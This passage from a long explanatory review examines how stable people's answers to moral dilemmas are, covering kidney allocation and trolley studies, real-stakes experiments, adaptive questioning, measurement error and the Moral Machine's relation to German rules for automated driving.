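| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| First controversial pair | 63% | 86% |
| Second controversial pair | 53% | 86% |
| Third controversial pair | 72% | 88% |

The second controversial pair was between a patient who would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, and one who would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three. In the first study, only one pair really divided the participants, and their average stability on it was 90%. Boerstler and colleagues put instability in controversial cases at around 10–18%, though the averages for these four pairs range from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

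These percentages understate how often two answers conflict. A participant who chooses their usual patient 86% of the time has a 24% chance of answering differently on two occasions, because either answer could be the unusual one. After allowing for differences in stability between participants, two answers by the same person to a controversial pair would differ about one time in five.

### Close calls change most

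Careless answering does not seem to explain the changes. Answers that took at least nine seconds were about as stable as the rest. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair that split people most evenly, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The second study asked participants to confirm every choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental clicks were rare.

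The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either. In one uncontroversial pair, the patients differed on all five features, as in the controversial pairs, and stability was still 99%. Stability depended on how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each participant's weights and score the patients. On the controversial pairs, participants with a wider gap between the two patients' scores gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43.

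That correlation could be partly circular. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, so wavering over a repeated pair would itself bring the two scores closer together. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study by much the same team, estimated the weights only from the other pairs and found the same link. However, it didn't correct for the fact that inconsistent people get smaller weights on everything, which makes every pair look like a close call for them. The earlier study had removed that effect by rescaling each person's weights. Because each study avoids the other's problem, the link is probably real.

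Some participants may change their answers without changing their views. A participant who is indifferent between two patients can pick one on one day and the other on another day while following the same policy. Someone torn between them, in the state of conflict that Flanigan and Si describe, could also waver.

### Do people change how they decide?

The six repeated pairs show only whether a particular answer changed. To look for changes in how participants decided overall, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table gives the second study's results for a type of model that can capture rules as well as weighted sums.

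| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80% |
| Artificial participant with fixed rules, different sessions | 89% |
| Different participants, all sessions combined | 73% |

The artificial participant always followed the same list of rules, starting with who had waited longer. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that real participants changed their decision-making model between sessions. But a participant with fixed priorities who occasionally gave an odd answer would also fall short of 89%. A fairer benchmark would add odd answers to the artificial data at about the rate people gave them on the repeated pairs.

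They also find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers. The amount of data probably explains some of this. The models used to compare different people were each trained on 300 to 600 answers, but each session's model was trained on at most 60. With so few answers, agreement could not exceed 89% even for a perfectly consistent person.

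### Trolley problems a week apart

People also contradict themselves in dilemmas that don't involve kidney patients. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each, somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the repetition less obvious.

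On average, 14% of participants crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average test-retest correlation was 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 minimum that psychologists conventionally accept. The average reversal rate is lower than the one in five for controversial kidney pairs, probably in part because the scale had a neutral midpoint. In an average dilemma, another 11% of participants moved onto or off that midpoint, and some of them would probably have reversed if they had had only two options.

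This instability does not seem limited to dilemmas. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that people's answers to two questionnaires of general moral statements were about as stable as their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider a correlation of 0.66 good enough for some purposes, but they object to using a single dilemma to classify someone as a utilitarian, since about one person in seven would get a different label the following week.

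### Noise, a change of mind, or a preference made on the spot

Suppose a participant gives a kidney to patient A in eight sessions and to patient B in two. She may have a settled preference for A and have misjudged a close call twice. The Bradley-Terry model treats every inconsistency this way. She may also have changed her mind, perhaps because she decided that years on the waiting list should count for more. Or she may have had no existing preference and formed one each time based on whatever caught her attention.

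Her stability score is 80% in all three cases because the formula ignores the order of her answers, which can help distinguish a change of mind from random error. If she changed her mind for good after the eighth session, her two choices of B are certain to be the last two, whereas the chance of this is 1 in 45 if she has a fixed preference and errs at random.

| Explanation | Ten answers to the same pair | Other signs |
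|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed preference | Odd answers in no particular order | A model trained on early answers predicts late ones just as well |
| A change of mind | One switch, which lasts | The person can give a reason, and predictions get worse after the switch |
| A preference made on the spot | Answers vary with what the person has in mind | Wording or the preceding cases shift the answer in a predictable direction |

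Repeating a pair within one session and again on other days would also help. If people give the same answer more often within a session than between sessions, something about the day is affecting their answers. The second kidney study has this design, though its stability scores combine both kinds of repetition.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence for researchers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% mortality rate. The paper also describes *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no view and reply to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political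 scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked some political questions again after a long interval, their new answers correlated only weakly with their earlier ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues think some unstable answers still show a preference. They consider it reasonable to record a weak preference for A if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind. Recording that preference would be a mistake if the other 25% came from the order of the options. Stable answers can also mislead, since a rater can consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

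Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for lasting changes of mind by asking 241 of their participants a third time. People persuaded by a reason should usually keep their new answer, but the odds of reversing between the second and third rounds were about five times higher for people who had already reversed on that kind of judgment between the first two. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and they accounted for only around a fifth of the reversals. People may misjudge why they changed their answers, but these results together make it unlikely that most reversals came from reasoning.

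Noise and construction are harder to separate in these data, because both predict that people will change back. The size of the reversals is a clue, since they averaged about 3.5 points on the seven-point scale, whereas someone who hovered around neutral could cross the midpoint by moving only two. A participant may think mainly of the five lives one week and of the killing the next. Researchers could test this by drawing attention to one consideration, chosen at random, before asking.

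### What happens to a model trained on earlier answers

If people's priorities drift, a model of those priorities should become less accurate over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* tested this with pairs of kidney patients described by eight features. The study had 1,410 participants and five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. The researchers analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. As in the earlier studies, each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session.

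Participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Their choices were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was only −0.12. Noise around a fixed preference would not produce this decline, so some participants probably changed how they decided, though on average not by much over two weeks.

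The researchers split participants at the median on how stable their answers were and on how stable the models fitted to their sessions were. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and kept changing how much each one counted.

Even the first pattern has two interpretations. People may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading the whole description, in which case their earlier answers represent them better. At the end of the study, participants with stable answers tended to overstate how many features they had used. The evidence is weak, but this fits fatigue slightly better, because a person who had deliberately settled on one feature should be able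 to say so.

A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Much of that gap was unavoidable, because if someone picks patient A 80% of the time in the same dilemma, even a perfect model will mispredict one answer in five.

The trend over time is more informative, because noise alone would keep the error rate high but flat. For the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the number of questions since training grew. The increase for models trained on the second session was not quite statistically significant. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes training methods that give recent answers more weight, which would help if people had really changed their minds but would make predictions worse if they were tired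 when they gave those answers. The paper concludes that choices alone, even over many sessions, do not reveal why people changed.

### Choosing the most informative question

Asking everyone hundreds of questions is expensive, so some researchers use *adaptive questioning*, also called active learning. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the person's priorities and picks the next question whose answer should improve that estimate most.

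Suppose a researcher wants to know how many extra years of life for one patient would outweigh the fact that the other has a dependent child, and the figure is between 0 and 16. The program first asks about an 8-year difference. If the participant chooses the patient with more years to gain, the figure must be below 8, so the program asks about 4 next. Four questions narrow the range to a single year. Random questions would take longer, because the participant's earlier answers would already settle many of them.

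The program can safely skip questions only if the early answers remain true. Suppose the participant's figure is 5 at first, but after two questions she decides that children matter more and her figure rises to 13. The program has already ruled out everything above 8, so it asks about 6 years and then 7, and concludes that her figure is between 7 and 8. With random questions, a researcher would eventually ask about 12 years and get an answer that contradicted the first one.

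Adaptive programs also select close calls, the questions that people answer least consistently. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these answers reveal the most about where a person's choice switches from one option to the other. A program that treats every answer as final would have no use for repeated questions, so it would never detect the inconsistency.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulated people to find out when adaptive questions lose their advantage over random ones. Most of the simulated people decided by weighted sums. The researchers asked each one up to 50 questions and tested how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 other choices. One adaptive method chose the pair closest to a tie under its current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair expected to reduce uncertainty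 most.

In some simulations, the simulated people changed their weights partway through. They dropped all but one feature, started using several instead of one, or switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When people cut down to their most important feature after 10 questions, it outperformed random questioning again within about 10 more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse.

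Adaptive questions also had less of an advantage when the program's model of how people decide was wrong. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who used if-then rules, people for whom one feature changed the importance of another, and people who considered features that the program didn't know about. The further these people's decision-making was from a weighted sum of the known features, the smaller the advantage became, because the program chose its questions to estimate the weights in that sum.

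The Bayesian method kept its lead even with a lot of noise when the simulated people had fixed weights and random errors affected only their final answers, but the lead almost disappeared when they drew new weights around a personal average for every question. This second kind of noise resembles preferences formed on the spot, so the reason people change their answers matters for survey design. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as ignoring the first few answers, but a researcher would need to know in advance what kind of instability to expect.

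### Stable averages from unstable people

The share of people choosing each answer can stay the same even when many individuals change theirs, for example if 15 people in 100 switch from patient A to patient B and another 15 switch the other way. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and closely reproduced the published results, although a large part of the variation in people's answers was effectively random.

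Random errors cancel only in the sense that they stop the average from jumping around. Like random clicking, they still pull it towards an even split. If a share $p$ of people prefer A and everyone gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, the observed share $m$ satisfies

$$m - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With errors in 10% of answers, a true majority of 75% would appear as 70%, and a larger sample would only make the 70% estimate more precise. To correct this bias, researchers need to repeat just one question, according to projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to software that applies Clayton and colleagues' correction. In this example, people would give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and a researcher could calculate the 10% error rate from that figure.

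That calculation assumes the same error rate for every question, but in the kidney studies nearly all the changed answers were on close calls. It also assumes that each person has a fixed preference and sometimes reports it wrongly. If people instead make up their preferences as they answer, the corrected figure would make public opinion look firmer than it is.

Errors can also lean in one direction. After Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two datasets used in training language models, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this change may be because the remaining raters were fewer and held different views, not because they made fewer errors. Even so, researchers should not assume that inconsistent answers will balance out.

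In a group average, other people's errors can offset one participant's mistakes, but this doesn't happen when her answers are used alone. If she gives her usual answer to close calls 86% of the time and her errors are independent, the chance that six such answers all match her usual choices is only 40%. A regulator studying public opinion can tolerate this much inconsistency, but it is too much for a tool meant to decide as one particular doctor would.

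Repeating the question helps if the variation in answers is noise. If someone prefers patient A but chooses A only 70% of the time, the majority of nine answers will match her preference about 90% of the time. But if she changed her mind after the fifth answer, the majority would reflect her earlier view.

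## Whether dilemma choices carry over to other situations

Someone who always gives the same answer to a dilemma may still act differently when the victims are real. Researchers cannot test this with deaths, so they have used electric shocks and money instead.

### A shock for one mouse or for five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students at Ghent University ten trolley-style dilemmas and had them rate how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, with five mice in one and one mouse in the other. An experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock.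 Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the scene and said what they would do.

Of the students who only read about the mice, 34% said they would let the five be shocked, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did. Ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted the readers' answers, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation. The odds ratio for choices in the laboratory was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has little predictive value for actual behaviour. However, students who had approved more of sacrifice in their ratings felt less doubt and discomfort about the real choice, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner.

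In one of four published commentaries on the study, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two hardly differ. They tested the difference between the two odds ratios and found no significant difference (p = 0.32), although the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the laboratory. The real choices are therefore compatible both with no relation and with one as strong as the readers showed.

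For each dilemma, the students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person and how appropriate it was not to. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting the second rating from the first, because the real choice was also between two options. This difference predicted the laboratory choices slightly better, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077). In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) objected that the subtraction gives the same score to a student who approves of both options and one who approves of neither. They accepted that their study was too small to show that the two odds ratios differed, but maintained that any relation with real behaviour was weak.

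Plunkett and Greene also thought the study had asked too much of trolley problems. They compared its criticism to faulting the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length, for failing to predict how well people see. They thought the dilemmas were most useful for revealing mental processes that people share, such as whatever makes nearly everyone more reluctant to push a man off a bridge than to pull a switch. This is a good defence of much research in psychology, but it doesn't help anyone who fits weights to individual visitors' answers, because those weights are supposed to describe how people differ.

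The laboratory choice may also have felt less real than intended. Asked afterwards, students said they had been 55% sure on average that no shock would come, though only 12 said they were certain the shocks were fake. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected to the deception and noted that they had already run trolley experiments with real stakes, including one in which choices affected how many donated meals went to children overseas. Bostyn and Roets replied that leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, and argued that withholding a distant benefit is different from hurting a creature in the same room.

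Students were more willing to redirect the shock in the laboratory than on paper. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues found in *What we say and what we do* (2012) that people were also more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real. People may generally underestimate how ready they are to cause harm, whatever they gain by it, so the laboratory result may not show that real stakes make people care more about the greater good.

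### Shocking people and destroying their pay

A later experiment used people instead of mice, and the shocks were real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues confronted 794 participants with three people who were working with the researchers and wore electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. Participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier.

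This time the earlier answers predicted behaviour. The paper describes the relation as moderate, but Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Neither the gender of the three people nor how close the participant stood to them made a significant difference. By contrast, *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a study in which people who felt physically closer to a potential victim were less willing to sacrifice them.

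Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. This is compatible with only a third switching if one option drew about four in five participants in each round, since two unrelated choices would then differ about a third of the time.

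These switches are evidence of the problem Flanigan and Si described, that a person's view of one case depends on what happens in the others. Someone who wants to share out the pain has no fixed preference between shocking one person and shocking two. From the first choice alone, a researcher would have classified such a participant as willing or unwilling to sacrifice one for two, and after seeing both choices might have attributed the change to noise. Other participants gave reasons that the usual theories leave out. One felt that the two people sitting together at least had each other, whereas the third was already unlucky to be alone.

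*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used trolley dilemmas that put money at risk instead of lives. In each of 15 scenarios, 301 online participants decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The researchers carried out some of the decisions, chosen at random. All the participants had answered six life-and-death trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, so the study is a demanding test of whether hypothetical choices reveal anything lasting.

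Participants who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely than the others to always minimise lost bonuses. But some of these decisions were easy because one track was empty. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, as in a real trolley problem, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant on a conventional two-sided test. Causing someone else to lose a dollar is also a small harm.

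Another of Dickinson's results suggests that the two tasks measure partly different things. Participants had taken a test of *cognitive reflection*, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Those with higher scores were more likely to minimise losses consistently when money was at stake, but less likely to minimise deaths consistently in the hypothetical dilemmas. If both tasks measured the same concern for the greater good, we would expect test scores to correlate with choices in both tasks in the same direction.

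Hypothetical answers therefore seem to predict real choices, but too weakly to forecast what a particular person would do. Dickinson describes the results with mice, including a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group, as mixed.

For self-driving cars, though, how people judge a decision may matter more than how they would act. Few Moral Machine visitors will ever have to choose whom to hit, but millions may read about a car that hit somebody. A visitor who would freeze at the wheel could still be outraged by a car that killed a child. In their commentary on the mouse study, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that hypothetical judgments can show how people evaluate others who face moral dilemmas.

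### What a willingness to sacrifice measures

Psychologists often call people "utilitarian" if they would sacrifice one person to save five. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone's interests equally. A utilitarian should therefore also give up a great deal to help strangers in distant countries, and should not favour family or friends without a good reason.

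Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary people who approve of the sacrifice are using commonsense moral ideas and have no such outlook. He and his colleagues tested this in four studies published the same year. People who approved more of sacrificing others tended to be more lenient about clear wrongdoing in business and scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits. They gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. Their approval was unrelated to whether they thought people should make sacrifices themselves to help distant strangers, even when the researchers spelled out the utilitarian reasons for doing so.

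In 2018, Kahane and colleagues wrote a questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. One is *impartial beneficence*, the view that everyone's welfare matters equally and that people should make sacrifices for strangers. The other is *instrumental harm*, a willingness to hurt some people for a better overall outcome. In the general public the two attitudes were largely independent, and people with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. The two were closely linked only among moral philosophers, probably because philosophers know that both views belong to utilitarianism.

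Two people might both divert the trolley for different reasons. The first gives a tenth of her income to fight malaria and finds killing the one person horrifying, but thinks five deaths would be worse. The second feels little about any of the six and saves the larger number. An AI system that inferred a general concern for humanity from their shared answer would be right about the first person but wrong about the second.

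Some evidence supports the use of trolley problems. Plunkett and Greene cite a 2018 study by Conway, Greene and others which, much like the CNI model, separated concern for outcomes from a weak aversion to causing harm. Measured separately, concern for outcomes was associated with prosocial motives. Simpson (2024), in a doctoral thesis, estimated separate tendencies to sacrifice oneself and to sacrifice others for the greater good. Both tendencies were stronger in people who scored higher on cognitive reflection, and telling participants to rely on reason increased both. These findings are compatible with the evidence against trolley problems if some people approve of sacrifice because they care about the outcome and others because harm bothers them less.

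Bostyn and colleagues thought their mouse experiment also supported the kinder interpretation. Students with more psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas but were no more likely to redirect the real shock. This is weak evidence because only about 30 students left the shock where it was, and a modest relation could easily go undetected with a group that small.

The Moral Machine measures neither of Kahane's two attitudes well. A visitor loses nothing by saving five strangers instead of one, so a large weight on the number of lives does not show that visitors would make sacrifices for strangers. And because the program varies which group is in the car's lane, a visitor can often save the larger group by letting the car go straight. We can infer from the weight that people think more deaths are worse, other things being equal, but it would be a mistake to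 extend it to questions such as how much a country should spend on foreign aid.

### Changing the viewpoint, the driver and the odds

Critics have long complained that sacrificial dilemmas are unrealistic. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* summarises an influential version of this complaint by the psychologist Christopher Bauman and colleagues. A study lacks *experimental realism* if participants do not take the situation seriously, *mundane realism* if nothing like it happens in everyday life, and *psychological realism* if people think about it differently from real moral problems.

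Making the cases more ordinary does not necessarily change the answers. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, by Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), notes that people still judged pushing and switching differently when the victims would lose a job, some income or property instead of their lives. Vividness has more effect. *Virtual Morality* (2016), by Francis, Howard and colleagues, found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person in a virtual-reality trolley problem, where they had to act, than in a written one. Later virtual-reality studies have generally found the same.

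Some of these experiments had people drive a virtual car. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld and colleagues had participants steer towards one of two obstacles, which could be people, animals or objects. A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted the choices well, so weighted scores like those fitted to Moral Machine data can also describe choices in simulated driving. But participants chose less consistently when they had very little time. In *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas Are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (2019), Faulhaber and colleagues found that participants mostly spared the larger group, and that other factors had a limited influence.

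Choices in virtual reality are still hypothetical, since participants know that the pedestrians are computer graphics. The results show that the preference for saving more lives does not depend on cartoon pictures or unlimited time to think, but they are weaker evidence about what a driver would do in an actual emergency.

Viewpoint affects some preferences more than others. Moral Machine visitors watched from above and were in no danger. In the *Science* paper that led to the project, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers. A manufacturer who wanted to predict sales would need to know which car people would choose for themselves.

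In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers in Dilemma Situations From Different Perspectives*, Kallioinen and colleagues (2019) varied participants' viewpoint and whether the car had a human driver. Participants who saw the scene as a pedestrian preferred to endanger the people in the car rather than themselves, but did not favour themselves over other pedestrians. Participants judged human drivers and self-driving cars in largely the same way, though they had a stronger preference for self-driving cars to minimise harm. The small preference for pedestrians over passengers in the Moral Machine data might therefore have been larger if the site had placed visitors on the pavement, or reversed if it had placed them in the car.

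The biggest difference between the Moral Machine and a real road is certainty. Every character in a Moral Machine dilemma is correctly identified, and everyone in the car's path dies. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes how much this differs from a real crash. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its software had apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. If a car's software cannot determine whether an object is a person, it should not act on a preference about that person's age.

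Even small differences in risk can outweigh the preferences that dilemmas measure. Take the girl crossing on red and the elderly woman crossing on green, and use the earlier visitor's weights of 0.5 for a life, 1.0 for youth and 0.6 for lawful crossing. The girl scores 1.5 and the woman 1.1, so if the car is heading for the girl and one of them will certainly die, it should swerve. Now suppose that braking hard in its lane would give the girl a 60% chance of dying, while swerving would give the woman a 90% chance. Multiplying each score by the risk gives

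$$\text{stay: } 0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.90 \qquad \text{swerve: } 0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$$

The car should now stay in its lane, although the visitor's priorities have not changed. Multiplying by the risk is an assumption that the visitor's choices cannot support, because none of them involved risk.

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder and colleagues told participants that a car could stay in its lane and brake or could swerve, and that either choice might lead to a collision. Participants responded to the probabilities when they knew them, but they tended to treat staying in the lane as a reasonable default even when swerving would have reduced the expected harm. The Moral Machine had found only a slight preference for staying on course. People apparently rely more on a default when they can't be sure what swerving will do than when they know exactly who will die, as the Moral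 Machine's visitors did.

The preference for saving more lives holds under most of these changes. The preference for staying on course gets stronger under uncertainty, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians depends on where people imagine themselves. Preferences about age, gender and status have been tested less outside pictures and questionnaires, and a car could act on them only if it recognised those features in a fraction of a second.

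### From public preferences to rules for cars

In 2017, a year before the main Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A 2021 German law made this prohibition a technical requirement for driverless vehicles. The table compares the commission's rules with some of the preferences that Awad and colleagues measured.

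| Preference among Moral Machine visitors | The commission's position |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets (strong) | Protecting people takes priority over protecting animals |
| More lives over fewer (strong) | Programming to reduce injuries in general may be justifiable, but victims may not be offset against one another |
| Young over old (strong) | Prohibited |
| Women over men, fit over overweight (weaker) | Prohibited |
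| Pedestrians over passengers (weak) | People who help to create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people |

The conflict is sharpest over age, because the public strongly prefers to spare the young and the commission flatly prohibits choosing by age. Awad and colleagues argued that a government that gives children no special protection has to explain why and expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they did not conclude that the commission should change its rule.

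How deep the conflict goes is less clear, because support for ignoring age depends heavily on how researchers word that option. The rule also has reasons behind it that do not depend on what people prefer. A state that ranks citizens by age when deciding whom to protect treats some of them as worth less, and the German constitution's guarantee of human dignity is meant to prevent this even when most voters would approve.

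The philosopher John Harris objected to the whole approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). As he reconstructs the argument behind the experiment, researchers find out what the public would prefer, treat that preference as public acceptance, treat acceptance as moral permission, and then program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris rejects every step, including the last, and argues that a majority cannot license the killing of someone in the minority just by preferring it. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin similarly called the experiment "no basis for policymaking" in the title of a 2019 letter to *Nature*.

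LaCroix directs a related objection at AI researchers who use the results as a *benchmark*, a dataset with a scoring rule for comparing systems on a task. A benchmark for labelling photographs can count how many labels are correct. But a dataset of moral dilemmas contains only what people chose, so the score measures how closely a program agrees with them. LaCroix argues that calling this score a measure of ethical behaviour substitutes survey data for moral facts. For example, a program that matched the Moral Machine's visitors perfectly would spare a dog over a criminal in many dilemmas.

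LaCroix also thinks that these researchers misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. Philosophers use trolley problems to look for principles, not as tests with an answer key. If a philosopher finds that most people would not push the man off the bridge, the next step is to ask whether the difference between pushing him and pulling a switch matters morally. The philosopher may decide that it doesn't. Someone who simply puts the majority answer into a benchmark hasn't considered that question.

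The voting-based system of Noothigattu and colleagues is LaCroix's main example of researchers moving from description to prescription. Its designers proposed using people's aggregated opinions because people have not agreed on the correct principles. This is reasonable, since democracies settle many disputed questions by voting without assuming that the majority is right. But voters usually hear arguments first, know that their votes will have consequences, and cannot vote away other people's basic rights. None of these conditions applied to Moral Machine visitors. LaCroix also reports the philosopher Hubert Etienne's objection that such projects rely on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair or right, and that opinions about such dilemmas may change considerably over time.

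These criticisms apply most strongly to people who treat agreement with the public as proof that a machine is ethical, and less to those who report a score only as agreement, as some studies of language models do. The data also remain relevant to policy. The Moral Machine's creators say they wanted to inform policymakers without dictating to them, and a regulator who plans to overrule a widespread preference is better off knowing that it exists.

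To anticipate a backlash, however, a regulator needs to know how people judge a car after an accident, and Moral Machine participants chose only what the car should do beforehand. Meder and colleagues came closer in their second experiment, where they told participants that a car had hit someone and asked them to evaluate its decision. Knowing about the bad outcome changed participants' opinion of the car less if it had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved. A rule that cars should normally brake in their lane might therefore be easier to defend after a death than Moral Machine participants' slight preference for staying on course suggests. The rule also would not require the car to guess anybody's age.

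## Asking people for their reasons and considered values

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people chose and left researchers to infer why. Researchers can also ask people to explain their choices. An explanation might show which rule someone followed when several rules lead to the same choice, and whether they stand by a preference that a model inferred from their choices. But people may not know why they chose as they did, and may make up a reason afterwards.

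### Thinking aloud about kidney patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024. They asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys, and to say which facts about a patient should count. Each participant then talked through three choices between two patients. The first choice was a trade-off between two features the participant had called relevant. The other two were the same for everyone and came from the study in which Boerstler and colleagues found that people often changed their answers.

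In the third choice, patient A had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain twenty. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A, but not all for the same reason. One thought ten years might let A's child grow up before losing a parent. Another felt the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. These two people look the same in a record of choices, but they might well disagree if A's dependent were already an adult.

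People also had different reasons for considering the same feature. Most participants thought time on the waiting list mattered, but some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some were thinking of the years a patient had suffered on dialysis, and some thought it fair to serve people in order. Only the last reason clearly favours a patient who has waited for years but is coping well. Some participants used a patient's drinking or smoking to predict whether they would look after a new kidney, and others used it to hold the patient responsible for being ill. A heavy drinker who has been sober for ten years might satisfy the first group but not the second.

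The interviews also bear on the assumptions behind weighted-sum models.

| What the models assume | What some participants described |
|---|---|
| A feature's weight does not depend on the other features | Dependents count only if they, or the patient, are young |
| Small differences count in proportion to their size | A two-year difference in waiting time is too small to consider |
| Only the difference between the patients matters | Waiting time counts only once it reaches about five years, when dialysis patients are at greater risk of dying |
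| Everyone combines the features in the same way | Some added up points for each patient, and others decided by a single feature |
| Preferences stay the same | Four of the 20 changed their minds about a feature during the interview |

Some accounts only sound contradictory. One participant said that waiting time carried more weight in the third choice because the patients were more alike in other ways. A weighted sum with fixed weights would behave the same way, since a difference in waiting time decides more cases when the other differences are small. When Cousins and colleagues built models that could represent people's shortcuts, the models predicted real choices hardly any better than weighted sums did. The shortcuts may seldom change the choice, or people may follow them less strictly than they say.

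Explaining a choice sometimes changed a participant's view. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two people changed their minds about whether dependents should count. Another had dismissed working hours as irrelevant but began to use them as a clue to a patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The researchers describe this as learning. If they are right, interviews help form people's priorities as well as record them. That may be welcome if the aim is to find considered values, but a model fitted to someone's earlier choices could then represent a view they have since abandoned.

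The interviews were much less informative about the size of trade-offs. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said giving each feature a weight came closest to what they had done. They could say which features counted for more, but not by how much. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, which is understandable since they were supposed to be on a committee writing policy.

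### From an interview to a graph of values

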